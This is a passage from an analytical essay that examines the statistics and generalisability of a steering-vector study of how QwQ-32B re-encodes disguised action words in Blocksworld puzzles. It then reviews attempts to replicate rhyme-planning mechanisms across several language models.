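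One way to avoid this is to average each naming's gain over the four layers and do a single test, which needs no correction. For cross-naming vectors, the mean gain would be 1.38 points. The published standard errors give only a range for *t*, from about 1.6 if the gains at the four layers were perfectly correlated to about 3.1 if they were uncorrelated. The one-sided *p*-value would then be between 0.07 and 0.004. Running this test on the study's data would show whether they contain fairly good evidence for steering or rather little.

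The published *p*-values are also too low because the fourteen namings the researchers used as units aren't fully independent. They were right not to use the 1,400 attempts instead, since Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against counting repeated measurements as independent observations. But all the namings contain the same puzzles. If steering happens to help with the block arrangement in one puzzle, it may help with that puzzle under several namings, and a new set of puzzles might give a different average.

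Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much this can matter on a test that puts the same mathematics problems into several languages. Treating every translation as a separate question gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62. The increase should be smaller for steering, since subtracting the baseline removes much of the effect of a puzzle's difficulty. To measure it, the researchers could use Miller's formula for differences with grouped questions:

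SE = (1/*n*) · √( Σ over puzzles *c* of [ Σ over namings *i* of (*d*ᵢ,𝒸 − *d̄*) ]² )

Here *d*ᵢ,𝒸 is the change in score on puzzle *c* in naming *i* (1 if steering turned a failure into a success, −1 for the reverse and 0 otherwise), *d̄* is the average change and *n* is the number of attempts. Squaring the sum for each puzzle makes the standard error grow when a puzzle's changes go the same way in many namings. A complete analysis would also account for grouping by naming.

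### The missing comparison with random vectors

At layer 20, cross-naming vectors raised accuracy by 1.79 points and random vectors lowered it by 0.36. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as confirmation that the gains don't come merely from disturbing the model. But they compare each kind of vector only with no steering, not with the other kind. As Makin and Orban de Xivry explain, a significant effect in one condition and a non-significant one in the control don't show that the two effects differ.

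The researchers don't report a paired test, which would subtract the gain from random vectors from the gain from cross-naming vectors for each of the fourteen namings and check whether the differences average more than zero. That average is 2.15 points, but the published figures don't give its standard error. If the two sets of gains were uncorrelated, the standard error would be √(0.97² + 1.08²) = 1.45 points, and *t* would be 1.5. The gains probably rise and fall together because they share a baseline, which would shrink the standard error. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1.03 points, and *t* would be 2.1.

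*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for a different use of steering. On mathematics problems in twelve languages, vectors made for each language averaged 65.87, compared with 62.43 for random vectors of equal length, and scored higher in ten of them. If the two kinds of vector were equally good and the results for each language were independent, the language-specific vectors would win in ten or more languages about 2% of the time. A similar count over fourteen namings would be easy to make.

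The random vectors are also a better control for the in-naming vectors than for the cross-naming ones, because the researchers matched their length to the in-naming vectors. The cross-naming vectors are shorter, since they average vectors that point in different directions, so they disturb the model less than the random ones do. If disturbance at layer 20 is harmful in itself, this may explain some of the cross-naming vectors' 2.15-point lead over the random ones. The in-naming vectors, which are the same length as the random ones, beat them by 1.93 points.

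Kharlapenko and colleagues also emphasise that the cross-naming vectors beat the in-naming ones, because this suggests that the useful part of a vector is the action's role rather than its wording. The cross-naming average is higher at all four layers in the table, by 3 to 12 puzzles out of 1,400. At layer 40, the gains differ by only 0.86 percentage points, which is less than one standard error if the two are independent, although the *p*-values of 0.021 and 0.274 make the gap look large. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) makes the same general point with a more extreme pair of *p*-values, 0.2 and 0.005, which correspond to results only about 1.5 standard errors apart, even before allowing for the error in both.

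### Overwriting the words with shared vectors

Mixing in a vector leaves most of the original activation in place. In a second experiment, called symbolic patching, the researchers replaced the entire activation. If QwQ has come to represent "attack" as an abstract idea of picking up, it should be able to use a vector that contains no trace of "attack".

They built the replacement for each action *a* as

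*r*(symbolic, *a*) = *r*(mean) + *s* · *v*(*a*),

where *v*(*a*) is the cross-naming vector, *r*(mean) is an average over all the actions and *s* is 10 or 20. They did the same for the facts. The description of the method has *r*(mean) as the average of the centred vectors, but those add up to zero, so it presumably means the average before centring. The replacement covered every action and fact word between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, at all layers up to a chosen one.

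Before choosing a control, the researchers found that QwQ stayed reasonably accurate even when they gave every action the same vector. Evidently the model can work for 2,000 tokens without separate activations for its action words. The prompt, including all the rules, and the rest of the trace were still intact. Good accuracy after patching therefore wouldn't show that the model was using the symbolic vectors, so the researchers compared correctly matched vectors with shuffled ones.

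The matched vectors did better at both values of *s*. Kharlapenko and colleagues present the result as a graph, without a significance test. The result shows that QwQ is sensitive to which vector goes with which word. Because these vectors are averages over all the namings, the sensitivity can't depend entirely on the wording of any one naming.

This result doesn't show that the matched vectors are adequate substitutes. According to the study's abstract, symbolic vectors can replace many of the originals with minimal loss of performance. Supporting that claim would require a comparison with the unpatched model, but the reported difference is between matched and shuffled vectors. Shuffled vectors can harm performance. Four centred vectors of equal length have an average cosine similarity of −1/3 with one another, so a vector for the wrong action tends to point away from the right one. Some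 of the advantage of matching, and possibly all of it, could come from the damage that shuffling does.

The scaling factor is another concern. In the toy example of the previous section, the cross-naming vector for picking up was (2, 0), and the average of the four original vectors was (0, 3.5). With *s* = 10, the replacement is (20, 3.5), although the first number stayed between -5 and 5 in the original vectors. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and averaging may shrink them a good deal, so a factor of 10 may partly restore their size. Still, such a large factor fits poorly with the researchers' aim of staying close to the model's normal activations.

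In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention all produce activations unlike the model's own. This is often harmless, because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. But they also constructed cases in which an abnormal activation produces the behaviour a researcher predicted through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Shuffling partly controls for this, since both conditions draw on the same set of vectors. The researchers could check the rest by measuring how far the patched activations are from ordinary ones.

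### Subtracting the vectors

Negative steering tests whether the model does worse without the new encoding. The researchers extracted in-naming vectors 4,000 tokens into the traces and subtracted them at the matching words between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, starting at layer 10. As a control, they subtracted shuffled vectors, because random vectors disrupted the model too little for a fair comparison.

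Accuracy fell by 2.3 points more than in the control when the subtraction ended at layer 20 (error 0.99), and by 2.9 points more when it continued to layer 30 (error 1.06). The larger drop is about a ninth of the average accuracy of 25%.

Statistically, this is the best of the three experiments. It compares the treatment directly with the control, which the published tests of positive steering don't do. The two drops are 2.3 and 2.7 times their errors. If those errors are standard errors over fourteen namings, the one-sided *p*-values are about 0.02 and 0.009, and both remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for two tests. The caution about shared puzzles applies here too.

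The control isn't neutral in this experiment either, but here it is biased in the opposite direction. The vector for a wrong action tends to point away from the vector for the correct one, so subtracting it slightly strengthens the correct action. The gap of 2.9 points may therefore arise partly because removing the correct vector lowers accuracy and partly because the control raises it. In either case, accuracy depends on how strongly the activations at each word point towards that word's own action.

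### Wrong vectors that help

An exploratory version of positive steering produced the result that least fits the researchers' account. They kept the same window, scale and formula but shuffled the in-naming vectors, so that every "attack" might receive the vector for "overcome". If the gains come from giving each word a better encoding of its own action, shuffling should remove the gains or hurt performance.

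Shuffled vectors helped in the first five layers, as random ones do, but hurt performance between about layers 5 and 20. From layer 30 onwards they helped again, about as much as the correct in-naming vectors did.

Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the vectors for different actions share structural components, so even a mismatched vector can sometimes help if it resembles the model's natural activations. They add that these runs covered fewer namings and layers than the main experiment, that the late effects varied, and that a fuller set of runs has yet to be done.

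One problem with their explanation is that centring removes any component that all four actions share, though two actions could still resemble each other, as stacking and unstacking do. Pushing in any direction along which the model distinguishes puzzle moves may also help at late layers, perhaps by making the words look more like moves of some kind. That would be different from encoding each particular action better. The result could also be noise, since the correct in-naming vectors gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points at layers 30 to 50.

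The lowest *p*-value in the steering table is for cross-naming vectors at layer 40, but wrong vectors seem to help around that layer too. Without a shuffled version of the cross-naming vectors at layer 40, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on correct matching. The layer 20 results are better evidence, despite their higher *p*-values, because the correct vectors helped there, random ones didn't, and shuffled ones did harm at around that depth.

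The researchers chose the value of *s* at layer 20, so the gain there will be somewhat inflated if they used the same 100 puzzles for that choice. The bias is probably slight, because they preferred a scale of 2/3 for its steadier effect across namings, even though 4/5 gave a slightly larger gain.

### Where the three experiments agree

Negative steering had an effect when the intervention began at layer 10 and ended at layer 20 or 30. Positive steering with in-naming vectors worked best at layer 20, and shuffling hurt performance around and just below that layer. The representations of words for different actions also begin to separate at about layer 20. The agreement among these layer ranges is stronger evidence that the vectors play a causal role than any single *p*-value. Most likely, in the first few thousand tokens of a trace, QwQ's success depends to a small extent on having the right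 action's vector at each action word in its middle layers.

The case is weaker for *refinement*, Kharlapenko and colleagues' claim that the vectors get better as the trace goes on. Every vector they report using for positive steering comes from late in a trace, so a vector for "attack" from 2,000 tokens might have worked as well as one from 7,000. The vectors also come only from successful traces, although the encodings converge across traces that mostly fail. Steering with early vectors and with vectors from failed traces would test whether the change during reasoning is what helps.

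Such a study is feasible but would need more puzzles. By Wang's rule, detecting a two-point difference 80% of the time, at the usual two-sided significance threshold, takes roughly 3,400 attempts in each condition. That is about 240 puzzles in each of fourteen namings, compared with the 100 used here, and more if the results for one puzzle are strongly correlated across namings. Running each puzzle several times would also help, because Wang finds that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions does.

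## Which parts of a finding could generalise, and what would justify it?

Suppose a larger experiment confirmed that QwQ-32B solves more disguised puzzles because it re-encodes the action words. "The finding generalises" could then mean at least four things. These claims differ in how much they predict about another model or task, and therefore in the evidence they need.

### Four versions of the claim

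The most specific version is that the same vectors work at the same layers. This can't literally be true of most other models. A vector is a list of numbers whose length depends on the model's width, so one from QwQ may not fit another model. Even if it fits, its tenth number doesn't correspond to the tenth number in a separately trained model's vectors. QwQ's base model may be an exception because QwQ started from its weights, but the base model broke down when Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to steer it on long traces. They also report that the layers that work best in QwQ differ between namings of the same puzzles, although noise alone could produce that pattern.

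A looser version is that another model has the same mechanism in a different part of its network. That model would have its own vector for picking up a block, perhaps at a different depth, and its later layers would use that vector to choose moves. To test this, researchers would have to extract the model's vectors and repeat the steering and the shuffled controls. Kharlapenko and colleagues extracted vectors from four further models and found that they converged across namings in all four. They report no steering in those models, so the evidence that the vectors affect accuracy comes from QwQ alone.

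An even looser claim is that the same broad phenomenon occurs, in which a model works out what a word means in the task at hand and uses that meaning instead of the everyday one. This could be true of a model that never forms a shared vector for picking up, and instead looks back at the rule for "attack" whenever it needs it. But any model that uses redefined words correctly must do something of the sort, so the claim adds little to what the model's answers already show. It would be more informative if it included some of the detail, such as that the change happens at the word itself and takes thousands of tokens.

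Finally, perhaps only the research method carries over, which is to rename the task many times, average the vectors, steer with them and compare the result with shuffled vectors. This looks like the safest claim because it predicts nothing about how any other model works, but it may be the first to fail in open-ended reasoning, where new names usually change the problem. Re-encoding could still happen there without this method detecting it. For example, a model reading a contract case might well re-encode "consideration", which in law means something given in exchange for a promise, but averaging over namings couldn't reveal it.

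### The universality hypothesis

The hope that such findings generalise goes back at least to *Zoom In*, an essay on image-classifying networks by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a feature is a neuron or direction that responds to something recognisable, such as a curve. They called this claim universality and labelled it speculative. They argued that it was worth stating strongly even if it proved false, and gave the example of Theodor Schwann, whose 1839 account of cells contained two claims that survived and one that was badly wrong.

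They described their evidence as anecdotal. Two simple kinds of feature, curve detectors and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, appeared in four well-known image networks. Low-level features also recurred in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual objects. This is decent support for generalisation across models, but much weaker support for generalisation across tasks, because classifying places and classifying objects are both image classification.

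Olah and colleagues also argue that, for better evidence, researchers would have to find matching features in several layers of several models, and then show that similar weights connect them. Correlated activity in two networks isn't enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures.

If the strongest form of universality held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If universality were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where only some lessons transfer. They suspected that recurring patterns of connection, which they called motifs, might eventually matter more than individual circuits. In one example, a network detects left-facing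 and right-facing dog heads separately and then combines the two. A motif is closer to the "broad phenomenon" version of the Blocksworld claim than to any particular set of vectors.

### Five ways for two mechanisms to match

Universality does not define "analogous". Trott (2025) addresses that question in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrowing psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. A complete map of one circuit in one model succeeds as idiographic research, but it gives nomothetic research only a sample of one, and nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be.

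In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott illustrates the problem with an invented finding that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the small model Pythia-14M link adjectives to their nouns. There is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this if someone retrained the model from different random starting weights, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with individual brains, and deal with it by comparing cells on several dimensions, such as gene expression and connections. Trott proposes five dimensions for language models, which he calls axes of correspondence. The table applies them to the Blocksworld result.

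| Axis | What two models would share | Corresponding Blocksworld claim | Evidence from the Blocksworld study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Moving a word towards its own action's vector raises accuracy | QwQ-32B only |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which the mechanism forms | Re-encoding exists before reasoning training | Convergence in two base models |
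| Positional | The depth of the mechanism in the network | Words for different actions separate at around layers 20 to 30 | Plots for QwQ and three other models |
| Relational | Connections to other components | Certain heads write the new encoding and certain later components read it | None |
| Configurational | A geometric arrangement in the weights or activations | Vectors for stacking and unstacking are closer to each other than to the other two | QwQ-32B only |

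Trott considers the functional axis the most important, and probably the only one on which two mechanisms must match to count as doing the same thing. The Blocksworld study has no evidence from a second model on this axis.

Trott's best candidate for a general mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came next will do so again. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. They form at similar stages of training and similar relative depths, and they work with heads that look at the preceding token. Only the configurational axis seems untested. Trott suggests that induction heads generalise because their job is defined by tokens rather than by a human concept, and because it directly helps with predicting the next token.

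By that standard, a vector for "pick up a block" is a poor candidate because it is specific to one invented puzzle. A general ability to adjust a word's encoding to its context is a much better candidate because it would help predict almost any text.

### A test on very similar models

Trott tried out two of the axes on perhaps the simplest mechanism available, the "1-back" head, which attends to the preceding token. He used Pythia, a family of small models whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. He took four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each that differ in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. At 16 points in training, he ran each model on ten English stories of about a thousand words each and scored every head *h* on each sentence:

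*R*ₕ = (1/(*n* − 1)) · Σ from *i* = 2 to *n* of *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence and *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that the head directs from token *i* to the one before it. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

Such heads formed at similar points in training across the models, with strong 1-back attention appearing after about 1,000 steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in their highest scores. The average correlation between two models' training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models the heads appeared somewhat earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

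The layer where the heads formed was much less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, Trott found only a weak tendency for the score to peak in the middle layers.

The correlations are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that start flat and rise once will correlate strongly. All the models also learned from the same data, which may determine the timing. A more serious limitation, which Trott acknowledges, is that he measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute. In Xu's experiment, disabling heads of this type greatly reduced Pythia 1B's performance but slightly improved OLMo 1B's, so a mechanism can be present in two models but useful in only one.

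One objection to Trott's approach is that his test was too easy. He replies that he meant it as a lower bound, because if findings didn't carry over between near-copies of one model, there would be little hope of them doing so in harder cases. That is fair, but it makes the positive result only weak evidence about models as different as QwQ and GPT-4.1. Another objection is that function alone settles whether two circuits are the same. Trott answers that agreement on the other axes makes a match more convincing, and that differences can be informative too. A third is that most developers release neither multiple seeds nor intermediate copies. Trott agrees that this makes the question hard to study, but he argues that the question still matters and notes that a study of position needs no intermediate copies.

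The remaining two objections question whether general laws are needed. The first is that interpretability might be idiographic, meaning that it studies individual cases. Trott concedes that generalisation would then not matter, but thinks that most researchers want general findings. The second is that automated tools might become good enough to analyse every new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of all the results. This seems a weak reply for a company that only wants to know about its own model, since it could just run the tools. The second objection is much weaker for generalisation across tasks, because a company can rerun an analysis on each new model before release, but not on every contract or case history that users will later submit.

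### What each kind of evidence supports

Trott's axes describe what might carry over, while Joshi and colleagues ask what claims a given experiment justifies. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

Association means that things occur together when nobody intervenes on the model. Probe results and the convergence of QwQ's vectors during a trace are both evidence of association, but neither shows that the model uses the information.

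The steering and subtraction experiments are interventions, in which researchers change something and observe what happens. They support claims about average accuracy under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering vector as a control handle. Showing that it is also a variable in the model's own computation requires more evidence, such as evidence that it works across different kinds of input. The cross-naming vectors provide some of this evidence because they work across vocabularies. However, the average for each action includes the naming on which the researchers then test it. Leaving that naming out would be a stricter test and easy to run.

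Counterfactuals concern a particular case. Suppose QwQ failed a puzzle without steering and solved it with steering. Would it have failed that second time if nobody had steered it? We can rerun the network without steering, but because of numerical instability, the rerun might also succeed by chance. It is even harder to tell whether QwQ would have solved the puzzle had it *understood* "attack" as picking up. Many different changes to the activations might count as understanding, and Joshi and colleagues point out that choosing between them takes a model of how the internal variables relate, which patching alone doesn't supply.

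They also list common gaps between evidence and claims, and find that about half of the claims they sampled from 50 papers could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. The gap that matters most here is between local sensitivity and a general causal role. An intervention may change a model's answer on certain inputs without being important to its behaviour overall. To close the gap, a researcher has to say which inputs the claim covers and average the effect over them:

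average effect = E over *x* ~ *p* of [ *f*(*x*, with the intervention) − *f*(*x*, without it) ],

where *f* is the score on input *x*, and *p* describes how often each kind of input occurs. Kharlapenko and colleagues did average their steering gains, so they went beyond local sensitivity. But their *p* consists of four-block puzzles in fourteen namings, each with equal weight, and the gain could be quite different for another *p*.

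Joshi and colleagues consider a pragmatic alternative, in which researchers choose a measurable task as a proxy for the real goal and judge methods by their success on it. They argue that this success is informative only if it reflects something that also matters outside the task. Almost nobody needs better accuracy on disguised Blocksworld for its own sake, so the value of an improvement there depends on meeting that condition.

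### Recalculating an effect for a new setting

A researcher can sometimes calculate what an effect would be under a different *p* without repeating the experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is legitimate. They call an effect transportable if researchers can determine it in a second population by combining experiments in the first with only observations of the second.

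Their opening example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles, where researchers have measured its effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then

*P*′(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ over *z* of *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) · *P*′(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means that the researcher sets the treatment to *x*, and *z* is the age group. *P* refers to Los Angeles and *P*′ to New York. The formula weights the effect measured in each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population.

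The same calculation works for steering. The following figures are invented, since the real gains are too noisy to show that steering helps more with one kind of naming than another. Suppose steering gains 3 points when the substitute words are unrelated and nothing when they share a theme, such as gardening.

| Kind of naming | Gain from steering | Share in the original study | Share in a new set |
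|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 3 points | 10 of 14 | 20% |
| Coherent theme | 0 points | 4 of 14 | 80% |

The average gain in the original study is (10/14 × 3) + (4/14 × 0), or about 2.1 points. The predicted average for the new set is (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.6 points, which can be calculated without steering the model on the new puzzles.

Reweighting is right only if the gain for each kind of naming is the same in both sets, and that can fail when *z* stands in for the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but affects neither treatment nor outcome. If New Yorkers are as old as Angelenos but learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unchanged result is wrong. Data on proficiency, treatment and outcome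 aren't enough to distinguish the two situations.

Something similar could happen with namings. Suppose that coherence itself has no effect, and that steering adds 4 points when the words don't contradict the actions and 0 when they do, as when "release" stands for picking up. In the original study, three quarters of the unrelated namings and none of the coherent ones are free of contradiction, which produces the same gains of 3 and 0. In the new set, half of the coherent namings are free of contradiction, so their gain is 2 points. The true average is then (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.2 points, nearly four times the prediction. A researcher who recorded only coherence could not have detected the problem from the original results.

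Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams to make such assumptions visible. These are causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, plus a marker on every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. In the first steering example, only the mix of namings has a marker. Kharlapenko and colleagues expect their result to hold for the Towers of Hanoi, which in effect leaves the link from vectors to accuracy unmarked for any puzzle with a fixed list of moves. That is a reasonable guess, but a study of one puzzle can't test it.

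Pearl and Bareinboim also discuss surrogate endpoints, such as cholesterol measured in place of heart disease. Convergence in the four other models is evidence of this kind. It shows that the intermediate step occurs in those models, but inferring that the step also improves their accuracy assumes that the link between the two is the same as in QwQ.

### Why the formula gives no answer for law

The invented table doesn't show how much the same steering would improve a model's legal reasoning. If legal vocabulary is classified as coherent, the table gives a gain of 0, but that figure would be for block puzzles written in legal words.

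The formula needs the effect of a defined intervention, *x*. In Blocksworld, *x* means adding a particular action's vector wherever that action's name occurs. This requires a fixed list of actions and recognisable words for them, which law lacks. The outcome, *y*, is also uncertain without an agreed standard for marking answers.

Even if researchers agreed on an intervention and a way of marking answers, they would need a *z* that captures every difference relevant to the effect. Legal problems differ from block puzzles in how much background knowledge they require, how vague the rules are and whether the facts are complete. Any of these might change the benefit of re-encoding. All three stayed the same throughout the Blocksworld study, where every puzzle had exact rules, for example, so researchers can't use its results to estimate how the effect depends on them.

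In a selection diagram, every variable would carry a marker. Pearl and Bareinboim describe this as the extreme case, in which there is no reason to think that the two settings share any mechanism, and no information from one can be used in the other. Steering could still help in legal reasoning. The gain could be zero, or much larger than in Blocksworld because legal terms recur throughout a long argument. The only way to find out is to measure the effect in legal reasoning itself.

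## Do other models work the same way?

Testing a finding about QwQ-32B on a second model is easier than testing it on legal reasoning, because the puzzles, the intervention and the scoring can stay the same. Kharlapenko and colleagues did some of this testing. But the most thorough attempt to replicate a planning mechanism concerns rhyme. Anthropic researchers first reported the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and five teams have looked for it in other models.

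### Four more models on the block puzzles

Kharlapenko and colleagues extracted action vectors from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Llama Nemotron Super 49B, and the base and instruction-trained versions of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. In all four, the vectors from different namings grew more similar to the cross-naming vectors during the trace, and the similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. The Seed base model converged slightly more slowly than its instruction-trained version, as QwQ's base model lagged slightly behind QwQ.

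Including QwQ, the five models have only three separately trained ancestors, so the other four are not independent replications. DeepSeek made its model by further training Qwen2.5-32B, which is also QwQ's base model. That base model already re-encodes the words when it reads a long trace, so the DeepSeek model probably inherited the ability, and its agreement with QwQ adds little evidence. Nemotron, which descends from Meta's Llama, and the two Seed models, which are closely related to each other, are better evidence.

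The shared timing is also weaker evidence of similarity between the models than it seems. For these four models, the researchers compared vectors only with averages taken at 7,000 tokens, and vectors from about that point will tend to match those averages best in any model. They made comparisons with vectors from other points in the trace only for QwQ, and those show a similar levelling off.

Convergence doesn't guarantee success either. The DeepSeek model and Nemotron solve far fewer of the disguised puzzles than QwQ does. They may re-encode the words just as well and fail for other reasons, such as losing track of the blocks. But re-encoding may also contribute little to their answers. Testing this would require an intervention.

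The DeepSeek model would be a good place to start because it has the same width and number of layers as QwQ, so researchers could try QwQ's vectors in it as well as vectors extracted from its own traces. QwQ's base model broke down on long texts, but the DeepSeek model writes an average of 8,500 tokens per disguised puzzle. If QwQ's vectors helped it, that would support even the most specific version of the claim, that the same vectors work at the same layers, though only for models with a common ancestor.

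### Newer models hardly need the plain wording

The best models have become far better at disguised planning tasks since Qwen released QwQ-32B in March 2025. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* covers 360 tasks from eight planning domains, and the disguised version of each task replaces every name with a random string.

| Model | Plain tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Change |
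|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The best conventional planning program solved 234. These tasks are also much harder than the ones QwQ attempted. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, while QwQ's puzzles had four.

Disguising a planning puzzle by renaming its terms still makes some models much worse at solving it. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld while keeping the shortest solutions the same. The model they tested produced valid plans for 67.5% of the puzzles with no renaming and 40% with complete renaming. It never refused a puzzle, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible moves.

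On Blocksworld alone, Gemini 3 Pro solved more tasks when they were disguised (39 of 45) than in plain wording (35). This may be partly because it recognised the puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld behind the random strings in its reasoning text. QwQ recognised the puzzle in only one naming, the one with random strings, but a stronger model may do so routinely.

Recognition can't explain all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, however. The model identified four of the eight domains. Disguising the names reduced the number of tasks it solved from 104 to 97 in those four, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never identified. So it can plan with meaningless names in domains it doesn't recognise, and those domains would be the natural place to look for re-encoding. But Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights, so outside researchers can't run the experiment.

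QwQ can still be used to show that a language model can re-encode words this way, and it is a reasonable stand-in for other open models of its generation. But it is a poor guide to how much re-encoding matters in the strongest models, which may re-encode the words within a few hundred tokens or translate the puzzle into familiar terms at the start. The gain from steering would probably differ too, since a model that already solves nearly all the puzzles has little room to improve.

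### How Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, which researchers call improvisation, or chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that leads to it, which they call planning.

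The Anthropic team used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

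*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the evidence in detail. In one test, the researchers suppressed both rhyme words and injected a feature for "green" at one token position at a time, and only the injection at the line break had any effect. In another, they injected planned-word features in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the transcoder missed some or Haiku doesn't always plan.

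The result includes three claims: at the line break, the model stores information about how the next line will end; that information is a particular word; and that information shapes the rest of the line. Any one of these could be true of a second model without the others.

### The same couplet in a small open model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

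They set two conditions for planning. First, a feature must encode the future word, meaning the word is among those whose probability the feature raises most. Second, subtracting that feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token between there and the future word, and remove the future word from the output. The second condition rules out features that merely predict a later word.

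No feature in Gemma met both conditions at any point in the line. The researchers also inspected the features behind the choice of "habit" by hand. Some responded to sounds such as "et", and others to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" or "must". The features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step. The researchers concluded that Gemma improvises on this couplet, although the same method detected planning in some of its programming answers.

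This result differs clearly from Haiku's, but it comes from a single poem, and Haiku showed planned-word features in only about half of the poems. The first condition may also miss a looser plan, in which Gemma represents only a sound at the end of the first line and selects the word later. The features for that sound might not rank "habit" among their top words.

Jacopin ran a much larger test on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, the size range of Gemma 2 2B. At the line break before a poem's last line, he injected features that promote rhyming words, then let the models write that line. In one version of the test with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. Across all four setups and 8,640 lines, the injection never reliably redirected the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with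 the injected word and still rhymes with the original poem.

Features that promote a word aren't necessarily the ones a model would use to plan it, so Jacopin also tried activation patching, which doesn't rely on features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced Gemma's activations at the line break in one poem with those from the other, in every layer. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference well within chance. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so they contained some information about the last word, but Gemma didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

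His position tests also give some reason for caution about the original. When the prompt ended right before the rhyme word, injecting the rhyme features worked almost only at the final token. But random features also promoted their own words most strongly at that token, though less than the rhyme features did. A peak at one position may therefore show only where an injection most affects the output, not where the model selects the word. This objection is less serious for Haiku, because the line break comes several words before the rhyme. The size of the effect also depended heavily on which feature was injected. In one small Qwen model, swapping one feature for another changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to nearly 34,000-fold.

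### Carrying a rhyme without preparing for it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, split planning into two parts and require both. In forward planning, a representation of a future word or concept causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

One study tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 985 opening lines. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels are enough. Its features suggest a simple procedure in which the rhyme has little influence on how the second line starts. Near the end of that line, features that detect the position seem to make the model attend back to the end of the first line. Features for the required sound then carry over and influence the last word.

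To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, given that the models rhyme only moderately well even without the intervention.

Backward planning required a more complicated test. Steering changed the middle of the second line as well as its end, but that doesn't show that the new middle was written to suit the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been written to suit that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often after it than after the original line, but it did so about equally often after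 both.

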